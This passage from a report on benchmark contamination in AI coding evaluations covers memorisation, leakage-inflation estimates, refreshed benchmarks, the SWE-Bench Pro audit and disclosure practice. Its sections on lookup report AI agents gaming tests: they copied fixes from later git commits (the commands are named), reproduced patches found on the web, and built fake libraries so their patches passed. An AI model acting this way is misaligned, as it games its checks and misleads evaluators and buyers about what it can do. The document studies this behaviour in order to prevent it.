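| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each scored about the same in all three agent programs. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the program, but it doesn't show how the models solved the cases. Every fix in the benchmark was public before these models came out, so they could have memorised some of the fixes and recalled them in each program.

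Inkling's lower score in Pi is no better evidence about memory, because the programs differ in many ways. For example, Pi and OpenCode came with a version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) that was different from the grader's. In 13 runs across the study, a model rebuilt part of a project with the wrong version and the grader crashed. These runs counted as failures, whether or not the model had fixed the bug.

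### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with tools may look up a solution during the test instead of remembering it. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, called this problem "solution contamination" in 2025. It is separate from data leakage, since a model released before the benchmark cannot remember the solutions but can still look them up if they are online.

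*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies models that answer questions by searching the web, and distinguishes three levels of contamination by how much a search reveals. For the Django username bug, the first level would be a search result showing that the bug belongs to SWE-bench. The second would be a page with useful background, such as the discussion of the original issue. The third would be a page containing both the problem and the patch.

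### The SWE-bench history problem

Agents could find answers in SWE-bench without using the internet. Each case comes in a container, a package that holds the project's files as they were before the fix and the software needed to run them. But the container also holds the project's history, which the program Git stores as a series of saved changes called commits. In 2025, users discovered that this history included commits made after the bug report, and sometimes the fix itself.

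An agent can easily read these commits with two Git commands. The command `git log --all` lists the commits from every branch, including later commits, and `git show` prints the changes in any one of them. For the Django bug, an agent could search the list for "username", open the right commit and copy the two changed characters.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the official containers had not properly removed the fixes. It warns that the flaw can also affect training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding the answer this way. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes models that read the human patch in the history of a SWE-bench Verified project and reproduced it exactly. CAISI searched its own records and found that Claude Opus 4 had opened some later commits, but never the one that fixed the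 bug it was working on.

SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later commits from the containers, but evaluators who downloaded the containers earlier may still have the old versions. SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. Gupta and colleagues found that the flaw raised affected models' scores by up to 6.9 percentage points.

Access to the history does not always help. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a model trained with these commands blocked did slightly worse when they became available. The researchers attribute the drop to the model never having learned to exploit them.

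### How much lookup changes scores

Successful lookups were rare in CAISI's records, making up at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs. o3 was the only model caught making them, on 2 of 498 cases. It downloaded newer versions of the code from GitHub or through a package manager, a program that installs software libraries.

Later models have done this far more often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports a study by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. An automated reviewer read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and took it from the project's history in another 9%. Cursor was still using containers from before SWE-bench's repair.

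Jain then replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to the sites that supply software libraries. The table gives the percentage of cases solved before and after these changes. SWE-bench Multilingual is a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Web and history open | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 |
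| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0 | 75.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 |

With access to the web and the repository history, Composer 2.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Without that access, it scored 3.6 points lower than GPT-5.4. Part of each model's drop may come from losing legitimate resources, because the restrictions also block documentation and older commits that a programmer could use. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Jain found that models tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

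A model may look up a solution it does not need. According to Jain, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55 of every 100 cases overall, yet blocking access to the web and history lowered its score by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues found that another model copied the solution from GitHub on 351 of the cases it solved. After they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them. As they acknowledge, blocking the internet can't show whether the model worked out these 237 fixes or recalled them from training.

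### A protocol for comparing interfaces

1. Choose the interfaces and cases in advance, and include some fresh tasks. Use the same text for each case everywhere.
2. Start every attempt in a fresh session. On a website, this means a new chat with memory and saved instructions turned off. For an agent program, it means a new copy of the container.
3. Record the model's name and exact version if available, the version of the agent program, the visible settings, and the time of each request. Send matching requests to both interfaces at about the same time.
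4. Run everything with lookup tools off. An agent still needs to edit files and run tests, but block its access to the web and replace the project's history with a single commit.
5. Run the same cases again with the tools on, and save the full record of what the model did.
6. Repeat each condition and compare the results case by case, as with prompt variants.
7. Apply each patch to a clean copy of the project and grade it there with the same tests.
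8. Search the records for lookups with an automated reviewer, and have a person check what it finds.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because some agent programs run their web search on the provider's computers, so blocking the container's internet connection does not stop it. Dan and colleagues turned these tools off separately and allowed the container to contact only the model. Blocking commands by name is a weaker method. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that forbids `git log` and `git show` and, where it can't disable them, counts any successful run that used them as a failure. This also penalises a model that only looked at old commits, and a model may still find the fix with a different command. Turning off web access also prevents the model from opening the links or images that some bug reports contain.

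The clean copy in the seventh step guards against a different kind of cheating. When Dan and colleagues cut off the internet, some models that could not download a software library made a fake version of it outside the project. Their patches passed the tests in the container where the models had worked but failed in a clean one.

CAISI points out that automated review is necessary because lookups can be too infrequent for spot checks to catch. Automated review can also miss lookups, so CAISI treats its counts as minimums.

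Testing a model through a chat website is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate five answers to each of 200 cases would take about 20 hours. Some providers' terms also restrict automated use of their websites, so an evaluator should check them first.

### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
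| Both interfaces score the same with tools off | The result does not depend on one interface | Whether the model used recall in both |
| One interface scores lower on public cases and fresh tasks alike | Settings, hidden instructions, model version or output processing affect the score | Which of these is responsible |
| One interface scores lower on public cases only | The interface may affect how much the model recalls | Whether the public cases and fresh tasks differ in some other way |
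| The score rises with tools on, and the records show lookups | Looking up answers probably raised the score | How many of those cases the model could have solved anyway |
| The score rises with tools on, and the records show no lookups | The tools helped in a legitimate way | Whether the reviewer missed some lookups |
| A different model gets a similar score | The result is not specific to one model | Whether both models trained on the same solutions |

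None of these outcomes is direct evidence of memorisation. The saved records may contain such evidence, for example a name that appears only in the hidden tests, but it counts only if the evaluator has confirmed that the lookup tools were off.

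## Estimating how much leakage raised the score

An evaluator who has found leakage will usually want to know how many points it added. Suppose that a share c of the benchmark cases was in the training data. Without the leak, the model would have solved these cases with probability p, and with the leak it solves them with probability r. If the leak has no effect on the other cases, it raises the score by

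inflation = c(r − p).

If c is 0.30, p is 0.50 and r is 0.90, the inflation is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. On a benchmark of 200 cases, 60 leaked, and the model solves 54 of them instead of the 30 it would have solved without leakage.

The same leak raises a better model's score by less, because that model would have solved more of the leaked cases without it. The table gives the inflation in points when r is 0.90.

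| Share of cases leaked | p = 0.50 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 24 | 12 | 3 |

An outsider can't observe any of the three quantities directly for a closed model. The developer keeps the training data secret, so c is unknown, and it also depends on whether a reworded copy counts as exposure. The pass rate r would be easy to measure if we knew which cases had leaked. The quantity p is the hardest to find because it belongs to a model that doesn't exist, one with the same training except for the leaked cases. In *LeakScale*, Singh could measure the difference only by training copies of a model with and without the answers.

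A common shortcut is to replace p with the pass rate on the cases that did not leak. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset, which makes this comparison possible. Suppose the model in the first example solves 50% of the clean cases. Its full score is 62%, so removing the leaked cases lowers it by 12 points. This equals the inflation if the model would also have solved 50% of the leaked cases without the leak. But if the leaked cases were easier and it would have solved 70% of them, the inflation would be 6 points, and the two published scores would still differ by 12.

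The shortcut can still show that a leak barely raised the score. For example, StarCoder-7B's pass rate was 3.5 points higher on the 1.08% of APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues found in its training data than on the rest. Even if leakage explains the whole difference, it added only 0.0108 × 3.5, or about 0.04 points, to the overall score. This estimate covers only near-exact copies. The shortcut also misses any benefit to problems that did not leak. Olmo 3, for example, improved on MBPP problems it had not trained on after it trained on rewritten versions of the others.

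### Splitting a benchmark by date

Fresh tasks offer a way to estimate the inflation without knowing which cases leaked. If they are as hard as the old cases, the model's score on them shows roughly what it would have scored on the old cases without the leak. In general,

old score − fresh score = c(r − p) + d,

where d is the difference that would remain if nothing had leaked. An evaluator tries to choose fresh tasks that keep d close to zero, and one way is to take old and new tasks from the same source and divide them by publication date.

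*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) is the best-known early example. It collected 511 problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter models came out in September 2023 and did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August. The base model solved about 60% of the problems from May and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's score fell on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, the training cutoff the paper gives for that model.

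Harder problems in the later months are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's drop, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same period. Scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady, so whatever helped DeepSeek was specific to LeetCode. Leaked LeetCode solutions would explain both findings.

The evidence for a third model, Mistral's Codestral, is weaker. It solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the period, about 150 were in the later group, and the 8-point drop would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points. Monthly scores are even less certain, because the benchmark had only about 18 LeetCode problems per month.

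Jain and colleagues estimated the noise in a score on 349 problems at 1% to 1.5%. They repeatedly drew sets of 349 from the same 511 problems, so the sets overlapped heavily. For a score of 28%, the usual formula gives a standard error of up to 2.4 points.

LiveCodeBench can no longer provide fresh tasks for new models. Its latest version has over 1,000 problems, but none from after 2025. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard with 90.52%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so high.

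### Refreshed and private benchmarks in 2026

Some newer benchmarks keep adding tasks, and others hold their tasks or the underlying code private. SWE-rebench adds tasks every month and marks a result in red if the tasks are older than the model's release. Its dataset page listed 860 Python tasks by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026).

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on companies' unpublished code. (It is unrelated to *RealSWE*, the study of reworded issues.) For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write new change requests for 87 open-source projects and published only 24 of the 100 tasks. Models may have learned these projects' code well in training, but the new requests have no public pull requests that models could have memorized.

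| Benchmark | Date of tasks or release | Tasks | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | February 2026 | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% |
| Real-SWE | September 2026 | 10 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | November 2026 | 100 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |

These scores are not comparable. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, and Pigott selected its final tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models. This selection lowers the scores regardless of leakage. GPT-6 Astra came second with 63.7%, not significantly behind Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%.

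The small number of tasks is a bigger problem for Real-SWE. Specific Labs collected 640 graded attempts from eight combinations of model and agent program, but those attempts cover only ten tasks. If we treat the tasks as a sample of company programming work, the standard error of the leading score could be as high as 15 points.

Fresh sets can also differ from month to month. AI-Radar, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 SWE-rebench tasks from January 2026, almost 14 points less than it scored on the February tasks. An evaluator who subtracted each score from the model's score on an older benchmark would get two estimates of inflation almost 14 points apart.

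Chance could explain this difference, since its standard error is about 10 points. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 in February, which is too small to include variation from the choice of tasks. The maintainers also changed the method that month by removing the worked demonstrations and the 80-step limit and, for some tasks, supplying the names of functions that the tests call.

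A different approach uses public programs but makes the solutions hard to recall. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program's documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read. The agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way as the program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* adds 50 held-out tasks of this kind.

Vetto acknowledges that models may have trained on the original source code, but argues that this need not enable them to rebuild a program from its behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. In the formula, c may be large while r − p stays small. This is plausible, but the reversal curse is only an analogy. The documentation may also reveal which program the agent is rebuilding, and so help it recall the code.

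### Why a gap between benchmarks is not the inflation

A model often scores lower on a new benchmark than on an old one because the new one is harder. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, shows this in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) by testing six models on two versions of its benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
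| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

The reference solutions in the new version change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the grading is stricter. These changes could account for all the drops. Leakage of the old tasks might have contributed, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

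Benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. On FrontierCode, a solution that fails an essential requirement gets no credit. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks in Senior SWE-Bench on the first attempt, but this "basic solve rate" ignores code quality. The difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks would therefore reflect grading as well as any effect of leakage.

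Comparing the score gaps of several models partly controls for the difference in difficulty between benchmarks. Jain and colleagues found that base models and closed commercial models scored about the same on HumanEval+ as on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, but many fine-tuned open models did much worse on the LiveCodeBench problems. For example, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on those problems.

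A gap this much larger than other models' is a reason to suspect that training favored HumanEval. It doesn't show that HumanEval itself leaked, since fine-tuning on many similar short exercises could have the same effect. SWE-2's drop on FrontierCode doesn't show leakage either, because a model that handles large tasks badly may also fall further than others.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

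The gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro is a misleading measure of leakage because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are harder and, as the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* points out, cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. In the second half of 2025, the best models scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified but only 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If leakage explained this whole gap, it would account for more than two thirds of the score on SWE-bench Verified.

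Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen to 80.3%, about the same as the best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The gap had almost disappeared even though SWE-bench Verified still contained the leaked cases, so the size of the gap can't have measured the effect of the leak. Models had improved, but some were also copying solutions from project histories, which led the testing company Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

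In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because its search for memorised cases had found leakage there to be rarer and milder. That search did not check whether the tasks were fair. In July, OpenAI published an audit that did:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken.
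2. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by looking around. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the problem, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

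OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. But the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find faults.

The audit found four main kinds of flaw, which affect scores in different ways:

| Flaw | Likely effect |
|---|---|
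| Tests demand details that the prompt doesn't mention | Correct work fails |
| The prompt leaves out requirements that a programmer couldn't infer | Reasonable work fails |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete work passes |
| The prompt points to the wrong behaviour | Work that follows the prompt fails |

For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the flaw that the engineers chose most often was weak tests. They called another 24.7% of the tasks broken, mostly because of flaws that make correct solutions fail. A model that failed all of that 24.7% and passed everything else would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, whether by guessing the missing details, remembering them or looking them up. Some of these tasks may also have been fairer than the engineers thought.

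Flawed tasks can also increase how much leakage raises the score. If the tests require a function name that nobody could infer, p is close to 0, but r may still be 0.90 for a model that remembers the fix. Leakage of 5% of the cases would then add 4.5 points. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, so a benchmark with less leakage doesn't necessarily have less inflated scores.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after the audit and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. The leading models already solve more than 95% of the version that Dan and colleagues repaired, which leaves little room to measure differences between the models.

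### Planting a benchmark in the training data

Researchers who train their own models can control the leak and measure its effect directly. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They kept the total amount of training data fixed for each model size, so extra copies replaced ordinary text.

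Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the leaked text scored about the same as models trained on none. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. However, a single copy was enough to make the reference solutions noticeably more predictable to the models, so low perplexity can reveal a leak that has not yet raised the score.

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. 100 copies made up about 2% of the data for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest.

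Long solutions were harder to recite, especially at high temperatures. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens. With 1,000 copies, the same change reduced scores by up to a factor of 40, to about the level of models that weren't trained on the test.

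To recite a solution, a model has to choose the right token every time. If it has a 99% chance of doing so at each step, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 tokens but only a 2% chance of completing 400. A model may also become more certain as it gets further into a memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore describe the average negative log-likelihood of token t as

Lₜ ≈ E + A t^(−α),

where E is the uncertainty that never goes away, and A and α describe how the rest shrinks. The chance of reciting all T tokens is then approximately

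P(T) ≈ exp( −E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) ).

If E is above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is less than 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is instead greater than 1, it levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), so the model can recite even very long solutions. The paper approximates the effect of a temperature τ by replacing α with α/τ. For example, if α is 0.8, a temperature of 0.5 raises the effective value to 1.6, which makes long recitation possible.

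Later training also changed the leak's effect. Training on more fresh text diluted the leaked problems and made heavily exposed models worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved these predictions in models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but worsened them in models that had seen more than ten. The researchers found that the latter models were learning to handle new problems while forgetting the memorised ones. If a model's test score drops after further training, the new score may therefore be less inflated.

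The researchers also found that a widely used grading program accepted only about 70% of MATH's reference solutions. A model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored no higher, which would have hidden part of the leak's effect. They worked with the program's developers to fix the error. Anyone planting a benchmark should first check that the reference solutions pass.

### What carries over from mathematics to code

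Schaeffer and colleagues did not test code, but the argument about length should apply to any text that a model recites token by token. Short bug fixes are therefore probably especially vulnerable to recitation. The fix for the Django username bug changes only a few tokens, so a model could recite it even at a fairly high temperature. The median reference solution in ExpertCrowd-SWE changes 471 lines, which would be much harder to recite in full.

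However, code doesn't have to match the reference solution to pass the tests. A model that remembers how a fix works can write it with different variable names, so the chance of exact recitation may understate how much recall helps. This may also be one reason rewording has such different effects in different experiments. When the researchers reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies there were. In *LeakScale*, larger models trained to recall a short choice kept nearly all their advantage after paraphrasing.

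The threshold of about 100 copies does not carry over to commercial coding models. The typical HumanEval problem has about that many copies on GitHub, but they would make up a far smaller share of a modern training set than the 2% in the MATH experiment, which makes memorisation less likely. Modern models are also thousands of times larger and can memorise text after fewer repetitions. We can't tell from the experiment which difference matters more.

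The small models also could solve almost no MATH problems without the leak, so p was close to 0 and any rise in the score was inflation. A current coding model can already solve many benchmark cases, which limits how much it can gain from a leak. But it may need to remember only one detail, such as the right file, to work out the rest. The MATH models were too weak to combine recall and skill in this way.

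Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could test for leakage by raising the temperature and checking whether the score falls sharply. For coding agents, this test would need fresh tasks as a control, because temperature also affects performance on problems the model has never seen. DeepSWE-preview, for instance, scored much lower on SWE-bench Verified at temperature 0 than at its recommended temperature. An evaluator who expected recall to be strongest at temperature 0 could misread that result as evidence against leakage.

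## Reporting the leakage threat in a paper or model release

Researchers usually discuss leakage in a section called "threats to validity", where they list reasons their results might be wrong. If they used a closed model, they can't search its training data, so many argue from their existing results that leakage had little effect. These arguments usually support a narrower conclusion than the one the researchers draw.

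### "The score is too low for leakage"

Li, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Nuances are the Key*, asked GPT-3.5 to find tests that expose the bugs in QuixBugs, a set of 40 small Python programs. Each test had to include an input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input. GPT-3.5 succeeded 28.8% of the time with ordinary prompting, and the researchers concluded from this low rate that leakage was probably insignificant.

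Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) make the same argument about Defects4J in *ASAD*, which presents a debugging system that decides how many agents to assign to each bug. The system's highest fix rate on Defects4J was 32.5%, but the researchers would have expected nearly 100% if the models had simply retrieved memorised fixes.

A model that scores 30% can't have gained more than 30 points from a leak, but its low score doesn't rule one out. Leakage produces near-perfect scores only if the model has memorised nearly every case and recalls it when prompted. StarCoder-7B, for example, solved only 4.4% of the APPS problems that were in its training data.

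Recall can also account for most of a low score. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 40 of 200 cases and can work out one case in eight without recall:

| | Cases | Solved with the leak | Solved without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Not leaked | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 60 (30%) | 25 (12.5%) |

The leak added 17.5 points, which is more than half of the score.

The low score on QuixBugs may also have come from the way the researchers prompted the model. In another experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 whether each program had a bug and, if so, to write two corrected versions. The model usually replied that there was no bug, and it produced only 6.8% of the possible corrected versions. When it first described what the program was for and then wrote new programs from that description, 74.6% of them were free of the original bug. QuixBugs consists of standard algorithms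 such as quicksort, so general knowledge could explain this success. But even a model that had memorised every correct version would have failed the first test if it didn't notice the bugs.

Besides citing the low score, Li, Zong and colleagues added seven programs from a November 2022 Codeforces contest, held more than a year after GPT-3.5's training cutoff. The table compares ordinary prompting with their own method, which has the model write new versions of a program and looks for inputs on which the original and the new versions give different outputs.

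| Programs | Ordinary prompting | New method |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs, all 40 | 28.8% | 75.0% |
| New Codeforces programs, three easiest | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| New Codeforces programs, all seven | 7.0% | 41.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 66.7% for Codeforces but omits that this covers only three programs. These three are the fairest comparison with QuixBugs, since the others need more advanced algorithms, but they are too few to detect anything except a very large difference.

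Majdoub and colleagues evaluate ASAD without fresh tasks. They cite Ramos and colleagues' finding that newer models show weaker signs of memorisation, and apply it to the Llama and Mistral models they used. They also ran ASAD on Defects4J with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, but their argument does not cover those two models.

### "The method beats a baseline on the same model"

Kulsum, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study of LLM for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been trained on the human fixes for their test cases. They doubt that memorisation explains why their method, VRpilot, outperforms the baseline, because both use the same version of ChatGPT.

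Both methods use the same model, so the fixes it has memorised are available to both. If both draw on them equally, recall raises both scores by the same amount and the difference between them is still valid. This argument supports VRpilot's lead, but recall may still inflate its score.

Even the lead may depend on recall, because one method can give the model more chances to remember. The baseline asks for a patch once. VRpilot asks the model to reason first, then compiles and tests the patch, reports any errors to the model and lets it try again up to four times. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of recalling a fix on each independent attempt and can't produce it any other way. It will succeed 20% of the time with one attempt and

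1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of the time with five. The second method would lead by 47 points, all of them from recall. Feedback can help further, because the names of failing tests may remind the model of the original project.

VRpilot's patches for ten security flaws in C programs passed the tests 64% of the time. Without feedback, the figure fell to 34%, about the same as the baseline's. Feedback may have helped because the model used the error messages, or because it had more chances to recall the fix. The pass rates alone don't show which.

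One failure in the study is more informative because the model apparently did not reproduce the human fix from memory. In LibTIFF, a library for reading image files, that fix rejects values above 16 bits, a limit the project's developers chose. VRpilot's patches instead used 64, the number in the error message.

The same-model argument doesn't apply to the study's Java results, because the Java baseline uses an older Codex model. VRpilot's two headline improvements are also in different units. The "14%" gain in correct patches on C is relative, from 50% to 57%, while the "7.6%" gain on Java is in percentage points, from 20.4% to 28% of the flaws.

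Majdoub and colleagues similarly argue that leakage would not produce such consistent gains over simpler methods. ASAD averaged 4,810 tokens per Defects4J bug, compared with 860 for a plain prompt, so the model also had more chances to recall a fix. The extra tokens don't fully explain the gains, since a version called ASAD-Max used even more and fixed slightly fewer bugs. But leaked fixes could have raised the scores of every version.

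To test whether a method's lead depends on recall, researchers can give the baseline the same number of attempts and then measure the lead again on fresh tasks. The QuixBugs study took the second step. Its new method led ordinary prompting by 46 points on QuixBugs and by 50 points on the three easiest new programs. The sample is small, but this result is better evidence for the method than the low baseline score.

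### "The model fails without examples"

Some researchers remove the worked examples from their prompts and, when the score collapses, conclude that the model had not memorised the answers. For example, the task might be to replace the variable part of a log message, so that `Connection from 10.0.0.5 closed` becomes `Connection from <*> closed`. If the model could recall the answer from the message alone, it would not need the worked examples.

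However, the examples also show the model what kind of answer the grader accepts. Without them, the model may explain the message instead of rewriting it, and the grader will mark this wrong even if the model has memorised the right answer. Examples from the benchmark itself may also help the model recognise the benchmark and recall more of it.

A better test replaces the examples with a clear description of the format, or with examples from an unrelated dataset. If the model then answers in the right format but still gets the content wrong, that is stronger evidence against recall.

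### "The prompt contains no names or bug numbers"

Rafi and colleagues took this precaution with 675 Defects4J bugs, although names in the code and tests could still reveal the project. The model also received stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed and, in Java, normally include full class names such as `org.apache.commons.lang3.StringUtils`. Unless the researchers edited the traces, some would still have identified the project. The bugs come from only 14 projects, most of them well known, so the model may not have needed a name to recognise the code. The model also has to remember less to find a bug than to fix it, because it only needs to recall which function changed.

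Researchers can check this kind of masking by showing the model the edited prompt and asking it to name the project and describe the fix. The masking has failed if the model can usually name the project, but a model that can't may still recognise the code while working on the task.

### What developers disclose

Model announcements often contain less about leakage than papers do. Ganhotra gives two examples from 2026. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI put an asterisk next to the SWE-Bench Pro score and noted that AI labs had seen evidence of memorisation. In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic disclosed that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

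Readers learn from these notes that the scores may be too high. To judge how large the effect could be, they also need to know how the check works, how many cases it flagged and what the model scored on the cases it didn't flag.

Developers also report results on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and no information about how it chose or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak through the public internet, but they may still enter the developer's own training data, and outsiders can't check them.

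### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

This happened with Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI launched in July 2026. It was the company's first model trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*).

Cursor evaluates models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the tasks come from its engineers' work. A tool traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave an AI agent. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* described regularly adding new tasks as a way to reduce contamination risk.

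In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. Cursor said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but that the size of the effect was unclear. It removed the snapshot from the data for future models. It also left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, but the caption to the results on its product page, *Grok 4.5*, lists CursorBench.

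The footnote is more useful than a general warning about memorisation because it identifies both the leaked material and the affected benchmark. It would have been more useful still with the date of the snapshot. The snapshot may have contained engineers' solutions to tasks they finished before that date, but for tasks finished later, the model could have learned only about the surrounding code. Cursor could have reported separate scores for the two groups, although the tasks might also differ in difficulty.

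Cursor has since released CursorBench 4.0 with new, longer tasks. The results table for this version includes Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5. Cursor describes the new tasks in its list of changes but doesn't say whether any old ones remain, so readers can't assume that the update removed the problem.

Readers also need the benchmark's version number to compare scores. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 at extra high effort, and Cursor reports 48.6% at the same effort on version 4.1. In Terminal-Bench, the part of the version number that changes determines whether evaluators can reuse old results. If the first number changes, they have to run the models again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the old answers, and if the third changes, they can reuse the old scores.

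### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, warned that the lack of standard guidelines made leaderboards less transparent. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The audit trail would accompany the score and cover:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which cases they removed
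- any names or other details that the tests require but the task does not state
- what the maintainers did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. He is thinking of buyers such as an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing the overall findings of its two SWE-bench audits without its verdict on each case, which other evaluators need to remove the same faulty cases and recalculate their own scores.

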